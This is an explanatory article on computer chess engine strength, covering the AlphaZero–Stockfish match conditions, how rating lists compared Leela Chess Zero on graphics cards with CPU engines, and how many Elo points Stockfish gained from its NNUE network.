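Laskos measured a larger effect in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*. In 1,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, the copy with 128 MB of hash memory beat the copy with 1 MB by 43 points. Laskos expected a smaller effect at DeepMind's slower pace, but he ran each copy on a single thread, so he could not measure the harm to 64 threads sharing one table. A loss of a few dozen points seems possible. DeepMind removed the problem in 2018 by giving Stockfish 32 GB.

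#### Fixed time per move

Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it. A fixed minute per move prevented this, but the 2018 time control allowed it again. AlphaZero's clock management was still crude. It spent one twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

Laskos also tried to estimate the combined effect of the clock, the opening book and endgame tables (which give the exact result of any position with few pieces). As a stand-in for AlphaZero, he used Stockfish with 12 seconds a move, playing against Stockfish with 3. The 12-second version won 19 games, drew 20 and lost 1. When the 3-second version received a book, endgame tables and a normal clock with the same total time, the 12-second version won 3, drew 35 and lost 2. Its lead fell from 168 rating points to 9.

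He thought the result was exaggerated because the book's author had in effect built the book to beat Stockfish. Forty games are also too few to give a precise figure, but the change is too large to be luck, so the complaint about conditions had merit.

#### The missing opening book

Larry Kaufman of Komodo argued that AlphaZero had effectively built its own opening book during training (Klein, 2017, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*). Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought a book would have narrowed the score but not changed the winner.

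DeepMind played an extra 1,000-game match in which Stockfish took its opening moves from Cerebellum, a large book computed with Stockfish itself, and AlphaZero had no book. Stockfish always chose the book's top move, so AlphaZero had to vary its own opening moves to avoid repeating games. This led to some losses, but AlphaZero still won the match.

Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, noted that the opening book gave Stockfish a substantial number of wins with White. A TalkChess member posting as Thomas A. Anderson read the percentages off DeepMind's chart. With White, Stockfish went from about 1% wins and 4% losses without the book to 9% wins and 18% losses with it. Its White score therefore fell slightly, from 48.5% to 45.5%, but its results with Black improved. The book produced more decisive games but apparently left the overall score much the same.

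#### The older version

By Lejeune's figure, the development version of Stockfish in December 2017 was already about 40 points stronger than version 8 in fast self-play. DeepMind therefore played another match, against the version of 13 January 2018. Pete reported that the result was virtually identical to the one against Stockfish 8. If so, a gain of about 40 points in self-play made almost no difference against AlphaZero.

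A contributor to *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* had predicted this, arguing that AlphaZero's wins had little to do with how deeply Stockfish searched. But a 40-point difference in fast games may also shrink at three hours a side, where draws are more common.

The 2018 match and the additional matches addressed every objection Romstad and Lejeune had listed, although no single match combined the newest Stockfish with an opening book. Lejeune's estimate of 100 points was too high. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half when DeepMind corrected the memory, clock and threads, but hardly changed when DeepMind switched the Stockfish version or added the book.

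### Did the starting position favour AlphaZero?

Both main AlphaZero matches began from the normal starting position, whereas CCRL's list uses games from varied openings. Two engines that tend to choose the same moves can then play much the same game repeatedly when they always start from the same position.

Laskos pressed this point against Matthew Lai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, a TalkChess thread where Lai, who co-wrote both AlphaZero papers, answered questions. If neither engine ever varied its play, and AlphaZero won with White and drew with Black, it would score 1½ points in a 2-game match and 1,500 in a 2,000-game match. The longer match would provide no more information because it would only repeat the same two games.

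DeepMind also ran matches from set openings. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes the paper's supplement, which lists 400 games from each common human opening and 100 from each of the 50 openings used in the 2016 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Lai confirmed that there were 12 human openings. Anderson read the scores in the last two rows below from the chart, so those leads are approximate.

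| Starting position | Games | AlphaZero's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 1,000 | 57.45% | 52 |
| 12 common human openings | 4,800 | about 59.5% | about 67 |
| 50 TCEC openings | 5,000 | about 57% | about 49 |

Laskos trusted only the TCEC openings, and for those he used a different result of 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses, a lead of 31 points. These seem to be the 100 games that DeepMind released from this match. The margin of error on 100 games like these is about 34 points either way, so 31 is compatible with both 49 and 52. On these figures, AlphaZero's lead did not depend on always starting from the same position.

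Many of the TCEC openings give one side a large advantage, which can hide a difference in strength between two engines. Lai described the extreme case, in which every opening gives one side a 95% chance of winning. Two strong engines would then each win with the favored side and score about the same, even if one were 500 points better.

DeepMind released no games from the extra matches against Stockfish with an opening book or against the newer version of Stockfish, so outsiders could not check those matches. It did release about 210 other games, 110 from the main match and 100 that started from TCEC openings.

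### AlphaZero with a tenth of the time

DeepMind also played matches in which Stockfish kept its three hours and AlphaZero had less time. With a tenth of the time, or 18 minutes plus a small increment, AlphaZero still won, although it searched only about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reported that Stockfish won when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time. The break-even point was therefore between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's time.

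Nakamura had complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop. The fairer conditions left this objection open because Stockfish's 44 cores, though far more than a laptop has, are hard to compare with TPUs. The time-odds matches partly avoid that problem. If AlphaZero had run on hardware ten times slower, it would have searched about as many positions as it did with a tenth of the time, so it would probably still have beaten Stockfish 8.

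### Why AlphaZero has no place on the rating lists

The volunteers who run the rating lists never had a copy of AlphaZero to test. When a forum member asked for the program, Lai replied that it was tightly coupled to Google's systems. He thought releasing it would take a lot of work and have little scientific value, since DeepMind had published the algorithms in detail.

A rating also depends on playing some of the same opponents as the other engines on the list. In its published chess matches, AlphaZero played only versions of Stockfish, not Komodo, Houdini or any other listed engine. The preprint does graph AlphaZero's Elo rating during training. Silver and colleagues computed those ratings from games at one second a move between successive versions of AlphaZero and Stockfish. They set the overall level from a published rating for Stockfish, so the graph still depends on a single outside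 opponent.

Klein put Stockfish's rating at over 3400, so adding a lead of 52 to 100 points would place AlphaZero somewhere around 3450 to 3500. Neither match supports grandmaster Wesley So's first guess, in December 2017, of 3700 or even close to 4000. If we ignore the difference in test conditions, the lead equals one or two years of the average rise on SSDF's list.

Even the lower estimate assumes that AlphaZero would have done as well against other engines as its results against Stockfish predict. Laskos doubted that the Elo model held for AlphaZero or Leela in a pool of ordinary engines. Lai said that AlphaZero and Stockfish won and lost for very different reasons, and that AlphaZero often lost to tactics because it searched too few positions to see them. AlphaZero might therefore have done better than ratings predict against engines worse than Stockfish at tactics, and worse than predicted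 against engines better at them. Its rating on a list could have been higher or lower than this calculation gives.

### Had Stockfish 11 overtaken it?

By January 2020 Stockfish had improved a good deal while still using a handcrafted evaluation rather than a neural network. Its developers announced version 11 as 50 Elo points stronger than the previous release and 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Simple subtraction would put Stockfish 11 ahead of AlphaZero by 98 points using AlphaZero's 2018 lead, or by 50 points using its 2017 lead.

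But the two numbers involve different opponents. The 150 points appear to come from games between versions of Stockfish, and the January 2018 match suggests that such gains may be much smaller against AlphaZero.

The draw rates don't match either. A player 150 points ahead scores 70%, so their win rate must exceed their loss rate by about 41 percentage points, and at most 59% of games can be draws. In the 2018 match, 84% of games were draws. If the developers measured the 150 points directly, their test conditions produced far more decisive games, and the same difference in skill gives a bigger Elo figure under those conditions. If they added up several smaller gains, the total could be 150 even with many draws, but it wouldn't be the result of any one match.

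AlphaZero may have improved too. In December 2018 ChessBase reported that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had said a stronger version already existed. By 2020 Stockfish 11 may well have matched or surpassed the AlphaZero of the *Science* paper, but nobody outside DeepMind could arrange the match. The closest substitute was a public engine of the same type, and the Stockfish developers reported that their program beat one, a neural-network engine derived from Leela, in the TCEC final in October 2019.

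## How was Leela Chess Zero rated when it needed a graphics card?

Leela was the first engine like AlphaZero that the public could run, so it was the first that the rating lists could test. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started the project in early 2018 from the code of Leela Zero, a public rebuild of DeepMind's Go program. Testers were used to comparing engines on the same kind of processor, but Leela did most of its calculation on a graphics card, and they had no common rule for how fast that card should be for a fair comparison.

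The effect showed up in the earliest ratings. In April 2018, about two months into the project, Albert Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, put the engine at about 2700 on good hardware. (This Silver is a chess writer, not the DeepMind researcher.) A week later, its first CCRL rating was about 2200. Jukes (2018), in *CCRL*, suspected that the testers had run it without a graphics card and thought that, if so, the figure meant little. By 26 May, CCRL had rated a newer version at 2651 ± 19 after 1,000 games, according to Vinvin (2018), in *CCRL 40/40 Rating List*. Further training probably explains most of that rise, since Vinvin was still asking whether CCRL planned to test Leela on a fast graphics card.

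SCCT, a smaller testing site, later found that Leela was over 300 points stronger on a GTX 1050 Ti, a cheap Nvidia graphics card, than on a processor alone. Most engines gain less than that in several years of development.

### Which card against which processor

CCRL adjusts thinking time only for differences in processor speed, because its benchmark doesn't measure the graphics card. In Banks's (2019) thread, *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (23rd November 2019)*, a member posting as crem guessed that Leela got the same thinking time as its opponents. If so, two testers with identical graphics cards but different processors would give Leela different amounts of computation.

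By March 2020, CCRL's rule of thumb was to count a GTX 1050 or any slower graphics card as one processor core, and the far faster RTX 2080 as several. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times explained the rule in a thread started by Schüle. The tester thought the GTX 1050 was actually equivalent to between one and two cores. CCRL also listed a version of Leela that ran only on a processor.

The graphics card depended on the tester. Chessqueen (2019) complained in *Why CCRL uses different GPU to test different NN Engines ?* that one neural-network engine had run on a GTX 980 and another on a GTX 1050. A contributor to *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (11th September 2021)* (2021) explained that testers choose what they test, so CCRL has no policy on any engine or network. In the same thread, Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, cited a benchmark in which one Nvidia card was 6.5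 times as fast as another that still cost 300 euros.

CEGT tried to keep the hardware constant. In the February 2019 thread *Lc0 and future of rating lists*, a CEGT tester said the group would treat Leela as a "black box" and run it only on the same two machines for the next year or two. Schüle later explained that CEGT had slowed its graphics cards down until they roughly matched Stockfish on one core. CEGT then ranked Leela with the other engines, including in a table of single-core engines. Larry Kaufman of Komodo objected to that table because an engine that needs both a processor and a graphics card has two processors, but he was happy to see Leela on the main list.

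SSDF could add Leela most easily because it already rated each program on a named machine, so Leela on an RTX 3060 Ti was just another combination of program and machine. Another list, *FGRL* (fastgm, 2020), included Leela in its 16-core table, with a rating of 3406 in June 2020.

| List | Leela's graphics card | Processor for comparison | Where Leela appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | GTX 1050, RTX 2080 and others | one core or several, depending on the card | main tables |
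| CEGT | two fixed machines, cards slowed down | one core | main and single-core tables |
| SSDF | RTX 3060 Ti | eight-core Ryzen 7 1800X | main table |
| FGRL | not stated | 16 cores | 16-core table |

Testing Leela was also slow. A CEGT tester told Schüle's readers in June 2020 that a machine could run five games at once between ordinary engines and finish 100 in 27 or 28 hours. With a neural-network engine, it could run only one game at a time, so 100 games would take almost six days. Leela therefore tended to have fewer games than its rivals and a wider margin of error.

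### Did Leela lead a list before NNUE?

Leela ranked first on a list that CEGT opened in June 2020. The list used a time control of 25 minutes a side plus 8 seconds a move and limited every ordinary engine to one core. On 5 July Schüle reported Leela first at 3507 ± 22 and Stockfish 11 second at 3447 ± 15. The 60-point lead is well outside the combined margin of about 27 points. By 2 August Leela had fallen to 3479 after 1,500 games, but Schüle still ranked it first, ahead of an unofficial NNUE build of Stockfish at 3458. Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the official program four days later.

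CEGT's main 40/20 list gives a longer view of Leela's progress:

| Leela version | Rating | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21.2 | 3446 | July 2020, tested earlier |
| 0.24.1 | 3493 | March 2020 |
| 0.25.1 | 3514 | June 2020 |

Stockfish 11 running on one core was rated 3447 on the same list, about the same as the oldest of these Leela versions. It was rated higher on more cores, so Leela never clearly led the complete list.

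*CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (19th October 2019)* (Banks, 2019) included a result of 94½–65½ for Leela on an RTX 2080 against Stockfish 10, which corresponds to a lead of 64 rating points. Albert Silver had expected more from such a card against four cores. Modern Times suggested that Leela needed more time than blitz allowed. In November 2019, Fat Fritz reached first place on CCRL's blitz list, also on an RTX 2080. Fat Fritz was the Leela program with a different network, which Silver had trained for ChessBase.

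An engine of Leela's type led a CCRL list about nine months before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own rating list, called the result nonsense because CCRL calibrated the processors but not the graphics card. Fat Fritz looked much less impressive on CEGT, which slowed its graphics cards. Its rating there was 3450 in July 2020, close to that of Stockfish 11 on one core.

Stockfish still led *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2020-07-11* (Sandin, 2020), with version 11 rated 3558, followed by two older versions and Komodo 13.1.

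### The TCEC finals

TCEC ran Leela on powerful graphics cards and Stockfish on a large multi-core machine. The two engines met in four of the five 100-game finals between late 2018 and July 2020. Leela missed the other final, in season 16, after finishing third in the qualifying division, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

| Season | Dates | Winner | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
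| 14 | Nov 2018 – Feb 2019 | Stockfish | 50½–49½ | 3 |
| 15 | Mar – May 2019 | Leela | 53½–46½ | 24 |
| 17 | Jan – Apr 2020 | Leela | 52½–47½ | 17 |
| 18 | May – Jul 2020 | Stockfish | 53½–46½ | 24 |
| 19 | Aug – Oct 2020 | Stockfish with NNUE | 54½–45½ | 31 |

The margin of error on 100 games with this many draws is 30 to 42 Elo points, so no single final here shows which engine was stronger. Over the four finals before NNUE, Leela won 56 games, drew 292 and lost 52, for a total score of 202 to 198. That is a lead of about 3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 18. Both engines changed from season to season, but on TCEC's hardware they were about equal for a year and a half.

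Leela ranked much lower on CCRL than its performance in these finals would suggest. In the same month that Leela lost the season 14 final by a single point, Schröder (2019), in *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (16th February 2019)*, quoted a CCRL table with Leela 0.20.1 in 45th place. Differences in hardware are the most likely explanation.

TCEC's hardware also affected the balance between the engines. In season 17, Stockfish ran on 176 threads, according to the Leela Chess Zero project's report on the match. If Stockfish had run on half as many threads, or Leela on slower cards, any of these close finals could have had a different winner.

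### The Leela ratio

The most popular way to match a card with a processor was to copy the conditions of AlphaZero's match. Dietrich Kappe devised a formula for this in 2018:

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish 9's positions per second

By the speeds in DeepMind's 2017 preprint, Stockfish searched 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero. A ratio of 1 reproduces that balance, and a higher ratio favours the graphics card. (The speeds in DeepMind's 2018 paper would make the constant 1,000.) *Interessanter Blog-Artikel*, a German forum post, reproduces the Leela blog's worked example. A laptop with a GTX 1070 ran Leela at 10,000 positions a second and Stockfish 9 at 1.41 million on one core:

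875 × 10,000 / 1,410,000 = 6.2

By this standard, the card was about six times too fast for one core. Kappe had wanted to discourage such matches. In *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, a thread started by corres (2019), Kappe recalled that people kept posting "breathless" results in which Leela on a fast card crushed Stockfish on a single core. By then he called his formula naive and outdated, but he still thought testers needed a replacement. Pohl still insisted on a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

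Pohl estimated that an RTX 2080 could search 36,000 positions a second with one of Leela's standard networks. Multiplying by 875 gives the equivalent Stockfish speed of 31.5 million positions a second, which would take about 22 of the laptop cores in the blog's example. CCRL's largest entries in the dispute over Fat Fritz used four cores. The ratio would be about 5.6 on paper with four of the laptop cores.

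The ratio also changes with thinking time. CEGT measured 1.25 to 1.3 on its machines at 10 seconds a move and 1.6 to 1.75 at 120 seconds. A card takes a second or two to reach full speed, so it loses a larger share of a short search. *How to find your Leela Ratio* (Laskos, 2019) estimated that the effective ratio in very fast games could be a third of the benchmark figure or less, whereas processor speeds varied by only 10% to 15%. Dividing 5.6 by two or three gives 1.9 to 2.8 for CCRL's blitz games, close to the values Pohl guessed.

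An even bigger problem is that Leela can use networks of very different sizes. In RogerC (2020), in *Stockfish 12 dominating CCRL*, Henk Drost posted the results of a tournament on a computer with an RTX 2060. Leela ran at 4,300 positions a second with a large network and 90,000 with a small one. A close relative of Stockfish 11 called CFish ran at 15 million on eight threads. Using CFish's speed in the formula gives these ratios:

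| Leela's network | Positions a second | Leela ratio | Rating lead over CFish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4,300 | 0.25 | 21.5 |
| Small | 90,000 | 5.25 | 0.9 |

On the same card and against the same opponent, the ratio was 21 times higher with the small network, yet Leela was about 20 points weaker. Counting positions therefore only makes sense if everyone uses the same network. Pohl accepted this and specified one network size for the benchmark.

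In the CCRL dispute, Crem also objected that recalculating the ratio for every new version of Leela would cancel out any improvement in its speed, because its opponents would get more time. Testers would have to keep the benchmark version of Leela fixed, as CCRL did with its processor benchmark.

Pohl later changed the time control as well. In *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, Leela has two minutes plus two seconds a move on an RTX 3060, and Stockfish has half that. He made this change because he had measured both engines on his computer and found that his processor was too fast relative to his graphics card, compared with TCEC's machines.

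### Price, power and age

Matching hardware by price is easier to explain to someone buying a computer. A contributor to the thread on the Leela ratio proposed comparing a machine that has a cheap processor, a cheap motherboard and an expensive graphics card with one that has an expensive processor and motherboard and a cheap card. The contributor admitted that prices change over time and vary between countries, so ratings based on them would not stay comparable for long.

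Others preferred to give each engine the same electrical power. In *the truth about leela and stockfish* (2018), one member suggested building two computers, each customised for one engine and limited to 1,000 watts. Power doesn't depend on shop prices, but newer chips do more work per watt, so this method favours whoever has the newer hardware.

Matching the graphics card and processor by year of purchase would correct for that, but this was difficult on CCRL because its reference processor was about twelve years old in 2018. In a forum discussion with H. G. Muller (hgm, 2018), one member thought no card more than six years old was suitable for Leela. Muller replied that testers could imitate an older card by giving Leela less time, even if cards and processors improved at different rates.

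These methods can give very different results for SSDF's pairing. AMD launched the Ryzen 7 1800X in March 2017 at $499 and rated it at 95 watts. Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 Ti in December 2020 at $399 and rated it at 200 watts. Stockfish had slightly better hardware by launch price, but Leela had about twice as much by power, and its card was almost four years newer. Leela also needed a processor of its own, which shifts the price and power comparisons further in its favour.

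### An example in which the leader changes

CEGT's 40/20 ratings from March to August 2020 allow a direct comparison between Leela and Stockfish, because the group tested Stockfish 11 on one, four and eight cores. Leela 0.25.1 was rated 3514.

| Stockfish 11 on | Rating | Leela's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 3447 | 67 |
| 4 cores | 3518 | −4 |
| 8 cores | 3515 | −1 |

By CEGT's standard, a Leela ratio near 1 against one core, Leela was 67 points ahead of Stockfish. For someone comparing the engines on a whole four-core computer, Stockfish came first by 4 points, which is effectively a tie. But that person's graphics card would also run at full speed, whereas CEGT had slowed its cards down, so Leela might well have regained the lead.

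Running both engines on the same processor would give a much clearer result. If Leela lost the 300 points that SCCT found, it would fall to about 3214, over 200 points behind Stockfish 11 on one core. Chess.com held a small match of this kind in August 2019. *What if, SF and Leela were running on same hardware?* (Nay Lin Tun, 2019) reported that the first two games were drawn, although Stockfish searched over 100,000 times as many positions, and that Stockfish won the third. Using the same processor is the most literal meaning of equal hardware, but Leela's developers never designed it for such a machine.

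### Leela after Stockfish adopted NNUE

In September 2020 RogerC reported that Stockfish 12, on one thread, had a CCRL blitz rating of 3690, about 50 points above Leela on an RTX 2080. That early rating may be unreliable. Stockfish had scored 89% over 695 games, with 540 wins and 2 losses, which by the Elo formula means its opponents were about 360 points weaker on average. Modern Times pointed out that Stockfish had not yet played any engine on the RTX 2080, because a different tester owned that card. Laskos suspected that Leela would still win a direct match.

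In a direct match on CEGT's own hardware, Stockfish 12 on one core won 11 games against Leela, drew 86 and lost 3, a lead of 28 rating points. Under CEGT's test conditions, Leela had therefore lost the lead it held over Stockfish 11.

Leela led the SSDF list for most of the next three years, ahead of Stockfish versions that used NNUE. Sandin (2021), in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28*, put Leela 0.26.3 at 3581 and Stockfish 13 at 3573. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) put the next Leela version at 3591 after 280 games, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) put it at 3575 after 772 games, with Stockfish 13 and 15 both at 3574. In May 2023, Leela 0.29.0 became the first engine above 3600, with 3610 after 297 games (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). That rating had a margin of error of around 40 points, and the previous version's rating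 had fallen as it played more games.

In TCEC's finals, by contrast, Stockfish won all six of its matches against Leela from 2022 to early 2025 and in the summer of 2025. The Stockfish project described Leela as the challenger in most of the major finals before the release of Stockfish 16. SSDF's graphics card and eight older CPU cores evidently favored Leela more than TCEC's machines did.

Leela remains competitive in 2026, but its ratings are still imprecise. On the Fischer Random list that Banks published in September, it ran on an RTX 5050 and shared fourth place with a rating of 4080. Its margin of error after 463 games was 21 points, a range that includes the ratings of every engine from first place to eighth. Stockfish 18 had a margin of 9 points after 5,897 games.

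### Schröder's 2026 list

In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder ranked Leela first in February 2026, with 3810.5 points to Stockfish 18's 3806.2. Games on his list are very fast, at 40 moves in 10 seconds. He ran 16 games at once between ordinary engines, each on a single core, but ran Leela's games one at a time and gave it a whole RTX 4080 graphics card.

Leela lost its 3,000-game match with Stockfish 18, scoring 49.3%. It ranked first because of an earlier match in which it scored 55.8% against Stockfish 17.1. Those two matches account for all 6,000 of Leela's games on the list, so its rating is based only on results against Stockfish.

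Andreas Matthies, who wrote the engine RubiChess, objected that the hardware was unequal. By his figures, Stockfish had a sixteenth of a processor that cost at most €1,000, or about €62.50 worth. Leela had the same share of the processor plus a graphics card that cost over €1,000, so its hardware was at least 17 times as expensive. At equal prices, Stockfish would have had the whole processor. It was only 4 points behind, so even a small gain from the other 15 cores would have put it first.

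Jonathan Rosenthal, another programmer, wrote that no fair configuration existed. Schröder agreed, comparing the problem to TCEC's finals, where people also could not say which engine had the better hardware. He still included Leela because he considered it the next engine after Stockfish and other lists neglected it. Rosenthal's remaining complaint was that Schröder's posts didn't state how much of the hardware each engine could use. Uri Blass said he would accept even a hundredfold difference in thinking time if the tester disclosed it.

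## How many rating points did Stockfish gain from its neural network in 2020?

The neural network made Stockfish about 90 Elo points stronger in a test that changed only the evaluation. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in its developers' own tests. Most of the rating-list figures are lower, between 50 and 110 points. These gains also include more than seven months of improvements to the rest of the program.

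### From test builds to Stockfish 12

Stockfish 11 came out on 18 January 2020. In July, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, developers put the NNUE code into a separate branch of Stockfish, and volunteers began testing its builds. Pohl (2020), in *SPCC*, tested the 28 July build in 7,000 games against seven engines. Its rating was 18 points higher than that of the 24 July build and 94 points higher than that of Stockfish 11.

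The developers merged NNUE into the official program on 6 August but left it switched off. To try it, users had to download the network file separately and turn on an option. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September, had the network built in and switched on, so anyone who tested it with its default settings was testing the network.

*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, by Doggers, takes its figure of 130 points from the developers' progression tests. These tests charted the program's progress since version 11 over 40,000 games on Fishtest, played at 60+0.6 on one core or 30+0.3 on eight, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. The release announcement gave no Elo figure, but in it the developers promised that version 12 would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped.

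### The gap between versions 11 and 12

The table lists the measurements of the total rating change from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12. The number of games is for Stockfish 12, and a dash marks a value that was not stated.

| Test | Time control | Threads | Opponents | Games | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishtest | 60+0.6 or 30+0.3 | 1 or 8 | Stockfish 11 | 40,000 | about 130 |
| Kaufman | 2 min + 1 s | 1 | Stockfish 11 | 500 | 116 ± 18 |
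| *Useful data*, UHO openings | 5+0.05 | – | Stockfish 7 to 15 | – | 174 |
| Same, "noob" openings | 5+0.05 | – | Stockfish 7 to 15 | – | 217 |
| Same, "8moves" openings | 5+0.05 | – | Stockfish 7 to 15 | – | 174 |
| Computer Chess Index | 8+0.08 | – | – | – | 168 |
| Same | 60+0.6 | – | – | – | 105 |
| Same | 144+1.12 | – | – | – | 90 |
| CCRL blitz | 40/2 | 1 | other engines | – | about 110 |
| CCRL | 40/15 | 1 | other engines | – | 44 |
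| CCRL | 40/15 | 4 | other engines | 544 | 35 ± 31 |
| CEGT blitz | 40/4 | 1 | other engines | 2,100 | 108 |
| CEGT | 40/20 | 1 | other engines | 1,003 | 97 |
| CEGT | 40/20 | 4 | other engines | 1,052 | 62 |
| CEGT, build of 24 August | 25 min + 8 s | 1 | other engines | 1,600 | 75 |
| FGRL | 60+0.6 | – | other engines | – | 66 |
| FGRL | 10 min + 6 s | – | other engines | – | 75 |
| FGRL | 60 min + 15 s | – | other engines | – | 51 |

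Every figure is positive, but the largest is six times the smallest. Ten of the 13 rating-list figures lie between 50 and 110 points. The gain tends to be larger in fast games and in games between versions of Stockfish, and smaller in slow games against other engines.

#### Matches among Stockfish versions

In Kaufman's 500-game match, from the thread started by daniel71, Stockfish 12 won 180 games, drew 301 and lost 19:

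score = (180 + 301/2) / 500 = 0.661

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.661 / 0.339) = 116 points

The margin of 18 points follows from the same counts.

The largest gaps between Stockfish 11 and 12 come from a tournament among versions 7 to 15, reported on the Stockfish wiki page *Useful data*. Each version played with three sets of openings, at five seconds a game plus 0.05 seconds a move. The gap was 217 points with one set of openings and 174 with the others. The margin of error on each rating is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain that difference. From Stockfish 10 to 11, the gains were only 24 to 32 points.

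#### Rating lists

The Computer Chess Index (2026) tested both versions on the same processor model and with the same openings at three time controls. Stockfish 12 led by 168 points at the fastest time control, 105 at the middle one and 90 at the slowest.

CEGT's results are close to the two slower ones. On its 40/20 list of 20 September, Schüle rated Stockfish 12 at 3544 on one core and Stockfish 11 at 3447. The gap was smaller on four cores, where Stockfish 12 was at 3580 in Schüle's December list and Stockfish 11 was at 3518. In blitz, Schüle reported a lead of 108 points in October. CEGT's 25-minute list had no result for the Stockfish 12 release, but it included a build from nine days earlier with the same network number, 82215.

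In *FGRL rating list, 60 sec + 0.6 sec*, fastgm (2020) reported that Stockfish gained 66 points from its neural network. In *FGRL rating list, 60 min + 15 sec*, where each side started with sixty times as much time, fastgm reported a gain of 51 points. A forum member quoted a gain of 75 points for the time control between these two.

CCRL's 40/15 list has the smallest gaps. Kaufman used the lists that Banks (2020) announced in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (17th October 2020)* to calculate gaps of 44 points on one thread and 40 on four, which he called "very small numbers compared to all other estimates". CCRL's blitz list showed a gap of about 110 points.

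Three weeks later the four-thread gap was down to 35 points. Banks (2020), in *Stockfish 12 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15*, put Stockfish 12 at 3516, give or take about 25 points, and Stockfish 11 at 3481, give or take 19. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 31 points, so the true gap on that list could be anywhere from 4 to 66. Another reason for caution about such gaps is that the same table rated a development version from October 2019 at 3493, 12 points above Stockfish 11, the official release that followed three months later.

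#### SSDF

*The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) ranked Stockfish 11 first just before NNUE, with a rating of 3558 and a margin of +48 and −42 after 330 games. A third of those games were against one engine, Vajolet2 2.8, and Stockfish 11 had not yet played any of the next seven entries on the list.

The nearest comparison on SSDF's later lists is with Stockfish 13, released in February 2021. It was rated 3573 in July 2021, a gain of only 15 points across two releases. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) ranks it first, nine points above an engine rated 3569, which implies a rating of 3578. Stockfish 15 and 16 were rated about the same on Sandin's December 2023 list, at 3573 and 3582.

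These gains are tiny compared with those in the other tests. In the Stockfish wiki's tournament, Stockfish gained 65 to 78 points from version 12 to version 13 alone. Stockfish 11's SSDF rating has a margin of error of more than 40 points, so the true gain could be about 50 points, but a gain of 130 at SSDF's slow pace of play looks unlikely.

#### A test without games

Schröder tried a quicker method in the same thread as Kaufman. He gave 71 engine versions one second on each of 40,000 positions and awarded points for the moves they chose. Stockfish 12 found the best move in 25,383 positions, or 63.5%. Stockfish 11 found it in 58.0% and Komodo 14, the next-ranked engine, in 56.0%. Stockfish 12's lead over Stockfish 11 was nearly three times Stockfish 11's lead over Komodo 14.

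His table also has an "Elo" column, in which Stockfish 12 leads by 174. But the numbers in that column are the points divided by 100, so they aren't comparable to ratings from games.

#### One thread against several

Some testers gave the older program more processor cores. On 4 August, in *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020), Kaufman reported that an NNUE build on one thread was 9 points ahead of Stockfish 11 on four threads after 200 games, which is well within the margin of error. In the tournament from RogerC's thread that tested Leela's large and small networks, a Stockfish build from 17 August ran on one thread with two different networks, and both setups finished within 5 points of CFish on eight threads. Each entrant played 1,000 games, for a margin of error of about 9 points.

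CEGT's ratings are consistent with this. Stockfish 12 on one core was rated 26 points above Stockfish 11 on four cores and 29 points above Stockfish 11 on eight. Jouni Uski, a regular contributor to Schüle's threads, concluded that NNUE was worth "quadrupling cores for free".

### The same program with the network on and off

Comparing two releases measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. On the day of the merge, Stockfish's developers published results that isolate the network's effect much better, because the merged program contained both the old evaluation and the neural network, and they could switch between the two.

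The larger test had 60,000 games at 10+0.1 on one thread. The side with the network won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543:

score = (24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000 = 0.6304

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.6304 / 0.3696) = 93 points

A further 40,000 games at 20+0.2 on eight threads gave 89 points. Both margins are about 2 points.

| | 10+0.1, one thread | 20+0.2, eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
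| Draws | 45% | 61% |
| Network's lead in Elo | 92.8 ± 2.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |
| Game pairs won | 15,833 | 9,793 |
| Game pairs lost | 4,459 | 1,657 |
| Pairs won for each pair lost | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In the second test, each side had twice the time and eight times the threads, or about 16 times as much computation, yet the network's lead barely changed. The result therefore wasn't limited to very fast games on one thread. It can't be assumed to hold for the slow games on CCRL's or SSDF's lists, though, because even 20+0.2 gives each side less than a minute in most games.

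But the ratio of game pairs rose from 3.6 to 5.9 while the Elo lead fell slightly. So converting "ten times more game pairs" into an Elo figure requires knowing how many games are drawn.

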